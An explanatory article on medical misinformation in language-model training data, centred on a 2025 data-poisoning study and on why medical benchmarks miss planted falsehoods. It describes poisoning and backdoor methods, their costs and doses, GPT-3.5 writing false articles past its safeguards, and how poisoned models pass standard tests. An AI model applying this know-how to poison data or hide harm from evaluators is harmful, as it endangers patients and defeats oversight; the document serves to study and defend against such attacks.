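# Medical misinformation in language-model training data, and why standard tests miss it

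## How can false medical text end up in a language model?

Medical misinformation in training data is false or misleading health text in the huge collections of writing that developers use to build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of it is ordinary error that was already on the web. Some could come from data poisoning, which is the deliberate placing of false or harmful text in a training collection to change what the finished model does. In a much-cited experiment, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, January 2025) reported that replacing as little as 0.001% of the training text with invented medical claims produced models that wrote more harmful medical text yet scored normally on the usual medical tests. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where neurosurgeon Eric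 Oermann and his team worked on the study, attributes the weakness to the models' dependence on unverified text from the web.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For instance, a model can receive the name DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

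During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the model gave probability p to the token the writer used, the program computes a penalty of −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Training aims to make the average penalty over the whole collection of text as small as possible.

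Suppose a collection of training text holds ten sentences that begin "Against influenza, antibiotics are", of which seven continue with "useless" and three with "effective". If a model gives "effective" the probability p and "useless" the rest, its average penalty is −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.3, where it is about 0.61 (with natural logarithms). A model that was closer to the medical truth, and gave "effective" only 1%, would have a penalty of about 1.39, more than twice as high, and training would push it back towards 30%. Training rewards a model for matching how often statements appear in the text, so it favours true statements only to the extent that people write them more often than false ones.

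Real models are less crude than this, because they predict from the whole passage so far and can learn that "effective" tends to follow text that reads like a supplement shop's, and "useless" text that reads like a clinical guideline. But they can still repeat false claims from their training data. Kalai and colleagues describe this problem with the old computing phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and cite the 2025 poisoning study as one demonstration.

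The main result of "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is that a model will produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then by the paper's estimate a freshly trained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. So a false medical answer does not by itself prove that the training text was false.

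### What a training corpus contains

The collected text is called a training corpus. The 2025 study used The Pile, a public corpus released by the research group EleutherAI. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources. That comes to roughly 260 billion tokens at the paper's measured ratio of tokens to bytes. Gao and colleagues repeat the sources they rate highly, so one pass through The Pile includes the PubMed articles twice and Wikipedia three times. The shares below account for this repetition.

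| Part of The Pile | Share of the text | Who can put text there |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages from Common Crawl) | 18.11% | Anyone with a website |
| PubMed Central (full biomedical articles) | 14.40% | Authors whose papers the archive accepts |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 10.01% | Anyone whose page Reddit users vote up |
| PubMed Abstracts | 3.07% | Authors in indexed journals |
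| English Wikipedia | 1.53% | Nearly anyone, subject to other editors |

The rest includes books, computer code, court opinions, patents and film subtitles. Biomedical literature is unusually prominent. PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine, supplied abstracts of 30 million publications, some dating back to 1946. Someone who wanted to add a false claim to these abstracts would usually have to get it past a journal's editors and reviewers, whereas anyone can publish a web page without such review. For OpenWebText2, Gao and colleagues used Reddit votes as a proxy for quality, but votes measure popularity, and popular health advice is not always good.

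Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. The scale makes human checking hopeless: Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, all collected in two weeks. Newer corpora lean on it more heavily than The Pile did. According to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, it provides 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, while Wikipedia provides 0.067%. (Those are shares of documents and the table gives shares of text, so the two don't compare exactly.)

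Even a carefully run site may carry text written by its visitors. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl. A reader can easily tell a hospital's article from the comment beneath it, but the corpus may store both as a single block of plain text. Developers filter crawled pages before training, which removes some of this material.

### The stages of training

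Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. False text gets in at this stage if it is on the web or in another source when the developer copies that source. The person who wrote it needs no access to the developer's computers and may not know which models will use it. Graf and colleagues point out that web-scale corpora are the hardest to vet, and that fixing a problem may mean retraining the model from scratch.

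Many medical models are made by continual pretraining, in which a developer takes a trained general model and continues training it to predict the next token on new text. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tests two such models, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, which were made by training Llama 2 and Mistral further on biomedical research papers. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) lists others, including MeLLaMA, which was further trained on hospital notes. A bad paper or an incorrect note could introduce a false claim. The added corpus is much smaller than the original one, so the same number of false pages makes up a larger share of it.

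Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples to fit the model to a task, such as suggesting a drug from a patient's notes. Whoever supplies the examples decides what counts as a good output. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes attempts to make commercial GPT models advise against COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen more often, and order scans that patients did not need. The researchers used 1,200 patient notes and tested fine-tuning and altered prompts separately.

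Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model trains on requests paired with good replies, and many developers add a step in which people rank the model's answers. False medical content could enter through the replies or the rankings. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* warns that a dishonest rater could teach a clinical model to recommend unsuitable drugs or undertreat pain in particular groups, though its cases are hypothetical and it reports none from a real hospital. Kalai and colleagues note that training after pretraining also reduces some inherited errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

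### Backdoors, trigger-free misinformation and false claims in the prompt

People often use "poisoned" for any model that repeats a medical falsehood, which lumps together three quite different situations.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, usually an odd word or phrase. *BadCLM* (2024) describes a clinical model trained to predict which patients would die in hospital. Its training data mixed normal records with records that contained a short trigger string and the wrong label. The model classified ordinary records well but misclassified those with the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that an attacker could make an emergency patient look safe and so delay treatment. Testers who don't know the trigger can ask such a model any number of ordinary questions and find nothing wrong.

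Trigger-free misinformation is planted text whose false claims shift the model's answers to normal questions, without any code word. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note that their "belief manipulation" can bias the answer for any user who asks about the subject, whereas their trigger attacks work only for someone who knows the trigger. Graf and colleagues wrote short passages claiming that the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine is better than Moderna's on measures such as side effects and protection, and mixed some of them into pretraining text. They then checked whether the model rated pro-Pfizer answers as more likely than the same answers with the names swapped. Averaged over this pair and two pairs of manufacturers, the models came to favour the promoted name. The 2025 study of The Pile is another example, since its harm showed up in ordinary medical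 text.

An experiment outside medicine shows more clearly how such text can appear in a model's answers without being asked for. For *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one set of models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. (Police had taken legal action against 183 people, and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.) They trained a second set on corrected versions of the posts and a third on neutral text, then asked all three for summaries, opinions and briefings on the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers came from prompts that never mentioned arson. The numbers are small, and the three training runs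 on false posts varied a lot (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12). But the comparison is a good one because it includes a matched control, a model trained in the same way on the same amount of text, with true or neutral text in place of the false. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of extra training.

A false claim can enter through the prompt, without any change to the model's training. The user types it or pastes in a document that contains it, and the model goes along with it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, reports that models given simulated patient cases with made-up clinical details often elaborated on those details, and that a warning in the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The wording of a question can be enough to produce a false answer. Jia and colleagues asked four general models whether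 there is any evidence that chelation therapy, a treatment that removes metals from the blood, treats cancer, and all four correctly answered that no reliable data support it. Asked *how* chelation therapy treats cancer, one stated that doctors use it for that purpose, and two others hinted that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. Across the study's twelve disputed claims, the share of answers that supported the falsehood rose from 10% with neutral questions to 31% with loaded ones. The training text may have made the models more susceptible to loaded questions, but this kind of test cannot show that anyone planted false claims in that text.

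### Deliberate planting and ordinary error

A sentence promoting a quack cure has the same effect on the model whether its writer believes it or is a saboteur, because training doesn't depend on the writer's motives. The amount of honest error already in the corpus therefore matters.

Public training corpora contain a fair amount of false medical text. Jia and colleagues searched three of them for their disputed claims and had GPT-4o, a commercial model, judge samples of the matching documents. In the first Dolma corpus, a predecessor of Dolma 3, about 31% of the documents that took a side on whether vaccines cause autism supported the link, an estimated 46,000 documents. The share was 61% for the claim that fluoride in water causes cancer and 66% for the claim that magnet therapy helps arthritis, although the magnet documents numbered only about 330. Most of the supporting text came from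 commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. These estimates are rough because they come from at most 100 documents per claim. Still, the models' false answers tracked the share of supporting documents more closely than their number, which fits the antibiotics arithmetic. None of the three models with open corpora denied the fluoride or magnet claims.

Outdated guidance is harder to recognise than myths because it was once correct and often appears in the best sources. Vladika and colleagues collected 512 questions on which the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, a review found that existing studies could not establish whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, and called for large, properly randomised trials. By 2019, the verdict was that they may help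 a little. Eight models gave the old verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts would give the old one a third of the time. Stronger evidence that models learn outdated guidance comes from their explanations, which often referred to reviews many years old, and from the Dolma corpus, where older reviews appear more often because websites have had longer to repeat them.

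Someone who plants false text deliberately has the advantage of choosing a subject on which almost nothing else has been written. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, did this as a test. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania and, in early 2024, posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) about it. The preprints thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole thing was made up. Yet by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

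It is unclear whether training played any part in getting chatbots to repeat the false claim. A chatbot with web search can fetch a page and place it in its own prompt, so the claim may have been in the prompt of an unaltered model. This is quite plausible, given the gap of a few months between posting and repetition. Some scientists also cited the fake preprints in their own papers, so the invented disease now also appears in text that nobody wrote to deceive.

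## What did the 2025 poisoning experiment do and find?

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a training corpus. The team replaced part of the corpus directly with invented medical claims, rather than putting false pages on the web and waiting for a developer to collect them. They then trained language models on the altered text and compared their output with that of models trained on clean text. This tests what false claims do once they are in a corpus, but it can't show how easily an outsider could get them there.

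### Sixty topics and 150,000 false articles

According to the technology news site TechSpot, the team searched The Pile for 60 topics, 20 each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They found over 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of all documents. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the corpus came from unmoderated web sources.

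The team then had GPT-3.5, a commercial model from OpenAI, write the false articles. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, an article for the news site Futurism, that they produced 150,000 within 24 hours. Any safeguards GPT-3.5 had against writing medical falsehoods did not prevent this. NYU Langone gives one example of the team's misinformation, a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The false claim is close to a true one, because surgeons do sometimes operate on the brains of patients who are awake, but they numb the scalp first.

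TechSpot quotes the description of these articles as "high quality", which presumably means they read like competent medical writing. If so, the model can no longer use style to distinguish quack claims from sound advice during training.

### Replacing text and training the models

The team replaced existing text with the false articles, so the corpus stayed the same size. If they had added the articles instead, the poisoned models would have had slightly more training than the clean ones, and a critic could have attributed the difference in results to the extra training.

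According to TechSpot, the team's main runs replaced either 0.5% or 1% of "the relevant information" on one of the three fields. The team then lowered the amount of misinformation in steps, down to 0.001%, to find where the harm would stop. These percentages may not be shares of the same total. The abstract by Alber and colleagues gives 0.001% as a share of all training tokens, while TechSpot's wording describes the larger figures as shares of the text on one field. If the 60 topics take up 4.5% of documents and the three fields are about equal, each field takes up 1.5%, and replacing 1% of that would alter 0.015% of the corpus. Going down to 0.001% would then be a 15-fold reduction. If the 1% was a share of the whole corpus, the reduction was 1,000-fold. Plotting harm against dose requires knowing which is right.

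The best-documented run is a separate one on vaccines. According to the researchers' figures, quoted by Tangermann, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles, which came to about 1,500 pages and cost US$5 to generate. The model trained on 50 million tokens of other text for every false article, which averaged 500 tokens.

The 2,000 false articles made up only 0.001% of the training tokens but a far larger share of the text about vaccines, which makes their effect less surprising. Most of the other text had nothing to do with vaccines, and a film subtitle or a court opinion does little to correct a false claim about immunisation. The share of vaccine text can be roughly estimated. The Pile contains 14 million references to 60 topics, an average of about 233,000 per topic. A run of 100 billion tokens covers a bit under 40% of the corpus's roughly 260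 billion, so it would include about 90,000 references to an average topic. Two thousand false articles would add about 2% to that. The figure for vaccines could be lower, because they are probably a more popular subject than average, or higher, because each false article dealt with vaccines throughout, while many of the ordinary references must be passing mentions.

The clean models trained on the original text, so they are a fair comparison for most purposes but not an ideal matched control. The poisoned vaccine model differed from its clean counterpart both in training on false claims and in training on 2,000 extra vaccine articles in GPT-3.5's style. A third model, trained on 2,000 *accurate* vaccine articles by GPT-3.5, would separate the effects of these two differences, much as the corrected posts did in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment. The published accounts of the medical study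 mention only clean or "control" models.

### How much more harm the poisoned models did

The poisoned models did worse than the clean ones at every share of false text in these accounts, but the figures are of different kinds.

| False text | Result | Kind of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% or 1% of the text on one field | More misinformation on the attacked topics, and more harmful content on other medical subjects | Direction only | TechSpot |
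| 0.001% of training data | Over 7% of answers contained incorrect information | Rate | TechSpot |
| 0.001% of training tokens, all on vaccines | 4.8% more harmful content | Increase over the clean model | Tangermann, quoting the researchers |

You can learn little about the effect of poisoning from the share of a poisoned model's answers that are harmful, because clean models also give harmful answers. If a poisoned model's rate is 7%, the poison had almost no effect if the clean model's rate is 6.9%, but more than tripled the rate if the clean model's is 2%. TechSpot gives no rate for the clean model.

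The vaccine result is more useful because it is an increase over the clean model, but the 4.8 percent could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the clean model gave 100 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, a relative increase of 4.8% would bring that to about 105, while an increase of 4.8 percentage points would bring it to 148. Tangermann quotes the researchers as reporting "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", and Artsi and colleagues write that harmful completions "increased by 4.8%", but neither phrase makes clear which kind of increase is meant.

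The reported 4.8% increase seems more likely to mean percentage points than a relative increase, though this is an inference from one P value and an assumed clean rate. In a summary for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, Carew rounds the increase to about 5% and gives a P value of 0.03836. If the poisoning had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 4 times in 100. The P value depends on the size of the gap and the number of answers the researchers judged. If the clean rate was 10% and they used an ordinary two-sided test of the difference between two proportions, a gap of 4.8 points would give this P value with about 400 answers from each model. A relative increase of 4.8%, which is a gap of only half a point, would need about 34,000 from each. A research team could reasonably judge 400 answers, but would probably need a program to judge 34,000. The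 clean model's actual rate would settle the question.

The two results at 0.001% don't reliably give the missing clean rate. Subtracting 4.8 percentage points from 7% would put it at a little over 2%, but the two figures may come from different models, since TechSpot doesn't say that its 7% refers to the vaccine run. News reports also easily turn an increase into a rate when they shorten a paper. The 4.8% deserves more weight because it comes from the researchers' own words.

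The results are reported to decimal places, but it is not entirely clear what counted as harm. The researchers write of "harmful content", TechSpot of "incorrect information" and Carew of "inaccurate responses". These terms are not equivalent, because an answer can be wrong without being harmful. A model that gets the year of a drug's approval wrong will hurt nobody, but one that tells a patient to stop taking insulin could kill them. None of these accounts explains who judged the answers, what rules they followed, or whether they knew which model had written each one. A judge who knows that an answer came from a poisoned model may well rate it more harshly.

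Artsi and colleagues describe the 4.8% as a rise in harmful completions to *adversarial* prompts, meaning prompts designed to draw out bad answers. They give no examples, so the prompts could be anything from mildly leading questions to outright requests for falsehoods. Jia and colleagues found that loaded questions roughly tripled the rate of false answers even in models that nobody had deliberately poisoned. If the medical team used similar questions, the result shows that poisoned models give harmful answers more often when a question is designed to elicit them, but we can't infer from it how often a patient asking a neutral question would get one.

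### Harm on topics that nobody attacked

The poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover, according to TechSpot. This is perhaps the study's most worrying result, because a developer who learned of fake articles on vaccines could not test the model on vaccines, fix what was wrong and trust the rest.

The accounts give no explanation, but at least two are plausible. The simpler one is that medical topics overlap. An article that makes false claims about a blood thinner will probably also mention strokes, surgery and other drugs, so training on it can cause errors on all of them, even if the researchers filed it under one topic. If so, the harm would shrink as subjects became less related to the targeted topic.

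The other possibility is that the model learns a general pattern from the poisoned corpus, namely that confident, professional-sounding medical text is sometimes false. Next-token prediction trains it to pick up any pattern that helps it predict text. A model that has learned this one might write more falsehoods on any medical subject, including ones that share no vocabulary with the false articles. Sorting the unattacked topics by how often they appear in the false articles could distinguish the two explanations. If the model also got worse on topics that never appear there, overlap can't fully explain the effect.

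TechSpot doesn't report how much the effect spread beyond the attacked topics, so the effect there could be nearly as large as on the attacked topics or much smaller. It also doesn't give separate results for each field. Those for neurosurgery would be especially interesting, because few people outside the profession write about it, which leaves less accurate text to outweigh the false articles. If poisoning worked better there than on common medicines, that would support the idea that the share of false text on a subject matters more than its share of the whole corpus.

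### Attempts to repair the models

The researchers tried several ways to undo the damage without retraining from scratch. TechSpot names two, prompt engineering and instruction tuning, and reports that neither worked.

Prompt engineering means changing the text that accompanies a question, for example by telling the model to answer as a careful doctor would. It doesn't change the model itself, so it can only influence which of the things the model has learned appear in the answer. This might work against crude misinformation. If a false claim appeared only in sales copy in the training data, asking for a doctor's answer should steer the model away from it. But the false articles in this experiment were meant to read like good medical writing, so asking for good medical writing might make the model more likely to repeat their claims.

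Instruction tuning mostly teaches a model how to respond to requests. Unless the tuning examples include correct answers on the poisoned subjects, they don't contradict the false claims, and the tuned model may repeat those claims in a more helpful tone.

The failure is evidence that the usual steps after pretraining don't automatically fix a poisoned model, but it is harder to say how widely this applies. The accounts don't include the number or subject matter of the tuning examples, or how much harm remained afterwards, and "ineffective" could cover a small improvement that the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Large developers also train their models much more after pretraining than a university team is likely to, and such training can remove some errors learned in pretraining.

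### How far the result can stretch

The models in this experiment had much less training than commercial ones. The vaccine model trained on 100 billion tokens, a twentieth of the two trillion that TechSpot gives for the largest LLaMA 2, a model Meta released in 2023. A model with so little training probably makes many medical mistakes even without poisoning. More training might make poisoning harder, because a stronger model is better at using context to tell which sources are reliable. It might also make poisoning easier, because a stronger model is better at memorizing text it has seen only a few times. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, so the 4.8% figure may not hold for a commercial chatbot.

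Carew names the use of a single training dataset, The Pile, as a significant limitation. The Pile's large share of biomedical literature should help counteract false articles. This effect would be weaker in a corpus made mostly of web pages, so the same number of false articles might do more damage. But developers of newer corpora may filter out more of the false articles before training. Repeating the experiment on a second corpus would show how much the choice of The Pile matters.

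Training also involves chance. Two models trained on the same text can turn out differently if they start from different random numbers or read the text in a different order, and Tian and Rizoiu's three runs on false posts varied a lot. A P value calculated from the number of judged answers ignores this variation, because it treats the two models as fixed and tests only whether their answers differ. None of the accounts mentions repeated runs for the vaccine experiment. If there was only one poisoned model and one clean one, a P value of 0.038 shows that those two models probably differ, but it is weaker evidence that the poison was the reason. The case is stronger because the larger amounts of false text also did harm. One borderline result could easily be luck, but luck would be unlikely to produce harm each time.

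The researchers did not find a share of false text so small that the harm disappears, but that doesn't mean any amount is enough to cause harm. A single 500-token article in a run of 100 billion tokens is 0.0000005% of the text, and it would be surprising if it made a noticeable difference to a model's vaccine answers. The experiment could not have detected much smaller effects than the one it found at 0.001%. The P value there was 0.038, so a slightly smaller effect would probably have missed the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the team had tested 0.0001% and found nothing, they could not have told whether the harm had gone or was too small to detect. Finding the lower bound would take many more judged answers and probably several models at each level of false text.

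This is decent evidence that a small amount of well-written false text can make a research model's medical answers measurably worse, but weak evidence of how much worse. Tangermann quotes the paper's recommendation against using language models for diagnosis or treatment until developers have better safeguards. That may be wise, but a rise of 4.8% in one small model is not enough to establish it, and the case for it also depends on how often unpoisoned models make dangerous mistakes. Carew drew a milder lesson from the same result. He regards medical AI tools as useful supplements to traditional references, but is critical of their answers.

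### GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 were not poisoned

The researchers altered a copy of The Pile and trained their own models on it, so nobody who used ChatGPT was exposed to a model from this experiment. Some accounts exaggerate what they did. NYU Langone's own page for physicians wrongly describes them as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. They had no way to change the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. They used GPT-3.5 to write the false articles, and mentioned LLaMA 2 only in an estimate of what a similar attack on a model of that size would cost.

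The vaccine model gave somewhat more harmful answers than its clean counterpart, but the researchers found no meaningful difference between poisoned and clean models on the standard medical tests. Tangermann's headline overstates the damage when it states that with 0.001% misinformation "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised". The article adds that the entire model "falls apart", but a failure that severe would be easy to detect.

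## Why did the medical benchmarks miss the harm?

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The models that Alber and colleagues poisoned scored as well as the clean ones. TechSpot quotes the team as finding comparable performance "across all five medical benchmarks", but doesn't name the five or give scores. NYU Langone describes the result as unexpected, but it is less surprising given the kinds of questions in the usual benchmarks.

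### What the benchmarks ask

| Benchmark | What a question asks | Possible answers | Score without medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | The diagnosis or best treatment for a patient in a short case | Four options | 25% |
| MedMCQA | A single fact from one of 21 medical subjects | Four options | 25% |
| PubMedQA | What a study found, given most of its abstract | Yes, no or maybe | 55% |
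| Medical parts of MMLU | An exam question in a subject such as anatomy | Four options | 25% |

MedQA's questions come from real and mock licensing exams for doctors. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 questions in English for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* and set aside 1,273 as the test. In one of their examples, a 27-year-old man has had pain when urinating since a holiday during which he had unprotected sex. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options are the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, plus the autoimmune disease lupus, and the model gets the question right if it chooses chlamydia.

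The questions in MedMCQA are shorter and closer to pure recall. *MedMCQA* (2022) describes 194,000 of them, taken from Indian medical entrance exams and covering 2,400 topics. MMLU is a general test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. Researchers often use only its medical subjects, which contain 1,089 questions according to *SEMA-RAG* (2026).

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) instead uses research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery makes an irregular heartbeat afterwards less likely. The model is given the question and the abstract with its conclusion removed, so it can read the results (16% of patients on statins had the problem, against 33% of the others) and answer yes. The test has 500 such questions, and a program that always answered yes would score about 55%.

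A program marks a multiple-choice test by either reading the letter the model writes or checking which option the model rates as most probable. Every question counts the same, so a model loses no more marks for choosing a lethal dose than for choosing the wrong nerve in a question about which one supplies a muscle.

### Too few questions on the poisoned topics

Suppose that 5 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions touch a poisoned topic, and that a model trained on the poisoned data gets all five wrong when it would otherwise have got them right. Its score falls by 0.4 percentage points. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error (how much the score would typically vary by chance with a different set of 1,273 questions) is about 1.4 points. The difference between the poisoned and clean models' scores would therefore be too small to seem worth reporting.

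The figure of five is only an illustration, and the 2025 team attacked topics in general medicine and medications that exams may well test often. But testing more of the poisoned topics would lower the score only slightly, because the poison changed only a small part of the models' output. If one MedQA question in ten touched a poisoned topic, and the poison made 5% of the answers to those questions wrong, the model would lose about six questions, or half a percentage point.

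A tester could compare the two models question by question, which removes the variation from the choice of questions. Five losses and no gains would look suspicious, but two separately trained models also disagree on many questions for reasons unrelated to the poison. In one matched pair that Tian and Rizoiu trained, one on true text and one on false, exactly one of the two models was right on 434 of MMLU's 14,042 questions. At that rate, they would disagree on about 39 MedQA questions. If each of those were equally likely to favour either model, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about six questions between their scores, more than the five lost to the poison.

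Benchmarks can fail to distinguish models that differ much more than this. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen recent models on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and a newer set of clinical cases. The four leading models came from three companies, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped on all four benchmarks.

Coverage can't be the whole explanation if, as TechSpot reported, the harm spread beyond the attacked topics. A general loss of medical knowledge large enough to cost 4.8 points on MedQA would be about 61 questions, far outside the chance variation. Either the spread was slight, or it affected what the models wrote more than which option they chose. (A third possibility is that the models knew too little medicine to lose 61 questions.)

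### The spleen experiment

Tian and Rizoiu tested how a false medical fact affects a benchmark by teaching a model that the spleen, which is on the left side of the body, is on the right. They started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with nine billion parameters. They trained one copy on true documents about the spleen's position and another on mirrored ones, which also placed the spleen beside the wrong ribs and kidney. Each copy was trained on 1,800 documents about the spleen and the same 1,200 unrelated ones. The two collections had the same number of tokens and used the words "left" and "right" equally often.

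The false training worked. On twelve test statements about position that were not in the training text, the truthfully trained copy always preferred the correct version and the falsely trained copy always preferred the wrong one. The researchers then tested all three models on all of MMLU.

| Model | MMLU score | Anatomy questions right, of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.4% | 106 |
| After true documents on the spleen | 69.6% | 84 |
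| After false documents on the spleen | 69.3% | 85 |

The model trained on the false claim scored 8.0 points below the original, but only 0.2 below a matched control trained on the truth, and that gap could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.1). Two more pairs of training runs gave gaps of 0.2 or less. Nearly all of the drop came from the extra training, probably because the model lost other knowledge while training on 1,800 documents about one organ. Anyone who compared it only with the original would have blamed the false claim for the whole 8 points. The comparison with the control showed almost no harm, even though the model now put the spleen on the wrong side.

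Poor coverage explains much of this. Only six of the 14,042 questions mention the spleen, and only two ask where it is. But the model trained on false information answered both of those correctly, so coverage isn't the full explanation. Two questions are too few to say why it got them right. The listed options may have steered it towards the right answer, or it may have memorized these questions and their answers during its original training.

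Models may have memorized some test questions, because the popular benchmarks are all over the web. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models did so for about a quarter of the questions, though some of these reconstructions must have been good guesses from distinctive options. A poisoned model might still answer a memorized question correctly by recalling the answer. But this could protect only part of its score, since every model they tested failed to reconstruct most of the questions it answered correctly.

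### Choosing an option and writing an answer

A multiple-choice question limits what a model can get wrong. For example, a model's training data might include false articles claiming that patients can stop insulin once their blood sugar looks normal. A MedQA question about diabetes might offer four diagnoses, none of which involves stopping insulin, so the false claim can't affect the score. But when the same model writes advice for a newly diagnosed patient, it can bring up the claim unprompted.

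PubMedQA is even less likely to reveal a planted belief, because the evidence is in the prompt. A model that had learned a falsehood about statins could still read "16% versus 33%" and answer yes. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire models showed a similar effect. When the prompt supplied the correct legal categories, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests. Some researchers omit the abstract from PubMedQA, which would be a better test of what a model has learned, at least if it can't look anything up.

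Models do much worse on medical questions when they have to write the answer instead of choosing it from a list. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 multiple-choice questions, gave the questions to twelve of their models, and had another model judge whether each written answer matched the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two versions of MedGemma, Google's model for medical use, fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. *ROUNDS* (2026) found the same pattern in diagnosis, where seven models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. On one set of skin cases, the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%.

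Lucky guesses account for only a small part of the drop in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions without guessing and guesses among four options on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 82.3% then means that k is about 76%, so guessing would explain only 6 of the 31 points. The rest presumably comes from clues in the options, ruling out implausible options, and questions that are too vague to answer without the options. Bad marking is probably not a big factor, since an independent expert agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 verdicts.

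This evidence shows that multiple-choice scores and written answers measure different abilities, and that a clean model can have a large gap between them, but it doesn't prove that the multiple-choice format hid the effects of the 2025 poisoning. The best evidence that a multiple-choice test can miss a falsehood a model has learned comes from a small study in which Tian and Rizoiu taught three models twelve false capital cities. They checked whether each model rated the true or the false capital as more probable, and separately had it write an answer. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote a false capital 17 times, and in 10 of those cases it had rated the true capital higher. A test that only ranked the two options would have marked those 10 correct. The same mismatch occurred five times in Google's Gemma-2-9B and once in a smaller Qwen model, and the opposite mismatch never occurred. The study used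 only one training run per model, so the counts are rough, but the direction is consistent.

Multiple-choice results also depend on factors unrelated to knowledge, such as the order of the options. In another of Tian and Rizoiu's pairs, one copy of the model was trained on the true capital of Spain and the other on a false one. The copy trained on the true capital chose option D on 41% of MMLU questions, up from 24% before the training. When the researchers reordered the options, that copy gave the same answer on only 56% of questions. This much instability makes a small real effect hard to detect.

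### Models with little to lose

A benchmark can also miss harm because the clean model already scored poorly. A model that guesses at random gets 25% on MedQA. It would get an average of 1.25 out of five poisoned questions right, so poison that made it answer all five wrong would lower its overall score by only about 0.1 percentage points. On PubMedQA, a weak model that always answers yes would still score 55%, regardless of any false articles in its training data.

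This floor is low, but real systems have scored near it. When MedQA was new, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried scored 36.7% on the English questions. By 2026, the models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored between 67.5% and 94.7%, so the problem should be much smaller for a current model than for a research model with little training.

The benchmarks may have missed the harm because the 2025 models already scored near the floor, the score expected from guessing. Their limited training makes this plausible, but neither the abstract nor TechSpot gives their scores. If the clean models scored about 30% on MedQA, misinformation could hardly have lowered the score, so we can learn almost nothing from the null result. A score of 60% would rule out this explanation.

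The spleen experiment shows that a benchmark can miss a planted falsehood even when the model scores well above chance. Both trained copies scored almost 70% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and their scores barely differed.

### A false fact in a guessing game

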